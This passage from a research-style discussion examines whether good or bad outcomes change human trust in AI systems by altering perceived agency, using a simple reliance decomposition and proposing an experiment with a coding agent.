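None of these experiments tested whether outcomes affect trust by changing perceived agency. Researchers have inferred this link from separate findings. Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence, Jones and colleagues measured persuasion, and Kox and colleagues varied the explanation for a failure. The card players talked about intentions, but only after the game, and nobody asked them how well the robot could plan or control itself.

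The evidence is better for one part of the link, the effect of humanlike qualities on trust. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) describes an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had humanlike features. But such features can make a machine seem friendlier as well as more of an agent, and the finding concerns the vehicle's features rather than its success or failure.

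To test the whole link, let $R_F$ and $R_S$ be how much people rely on a system after a bad and a good outcome, with its behaviour held the same. Then

$$R_F - R_S = d + g\Delta,$$

where $g$ is how much each point of perceived agency changes reliance, and $d$ is the effect of the outcome by every other route, such as anger or a lower opinion of the system's competence. If $\Delta$ is zero, perceived agency can't explain any average change in trust, however large that change is.

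The sign of $g$ is also uncertain, because an agent that can plan may seem better able both to do a job well and to work against its user. A researcher could estimate $g$ by describing the same coding agent as more or less able to plan, as Dawtry and Callan did with their military robot, and then asking people how many of its next 20 jobs they would let it do unsupervised. The researcher could also ask separately how many of those jobs they expect it to get right, to see whether any change in reliance came from their estimate of its reliability or from suspicion about its aims.
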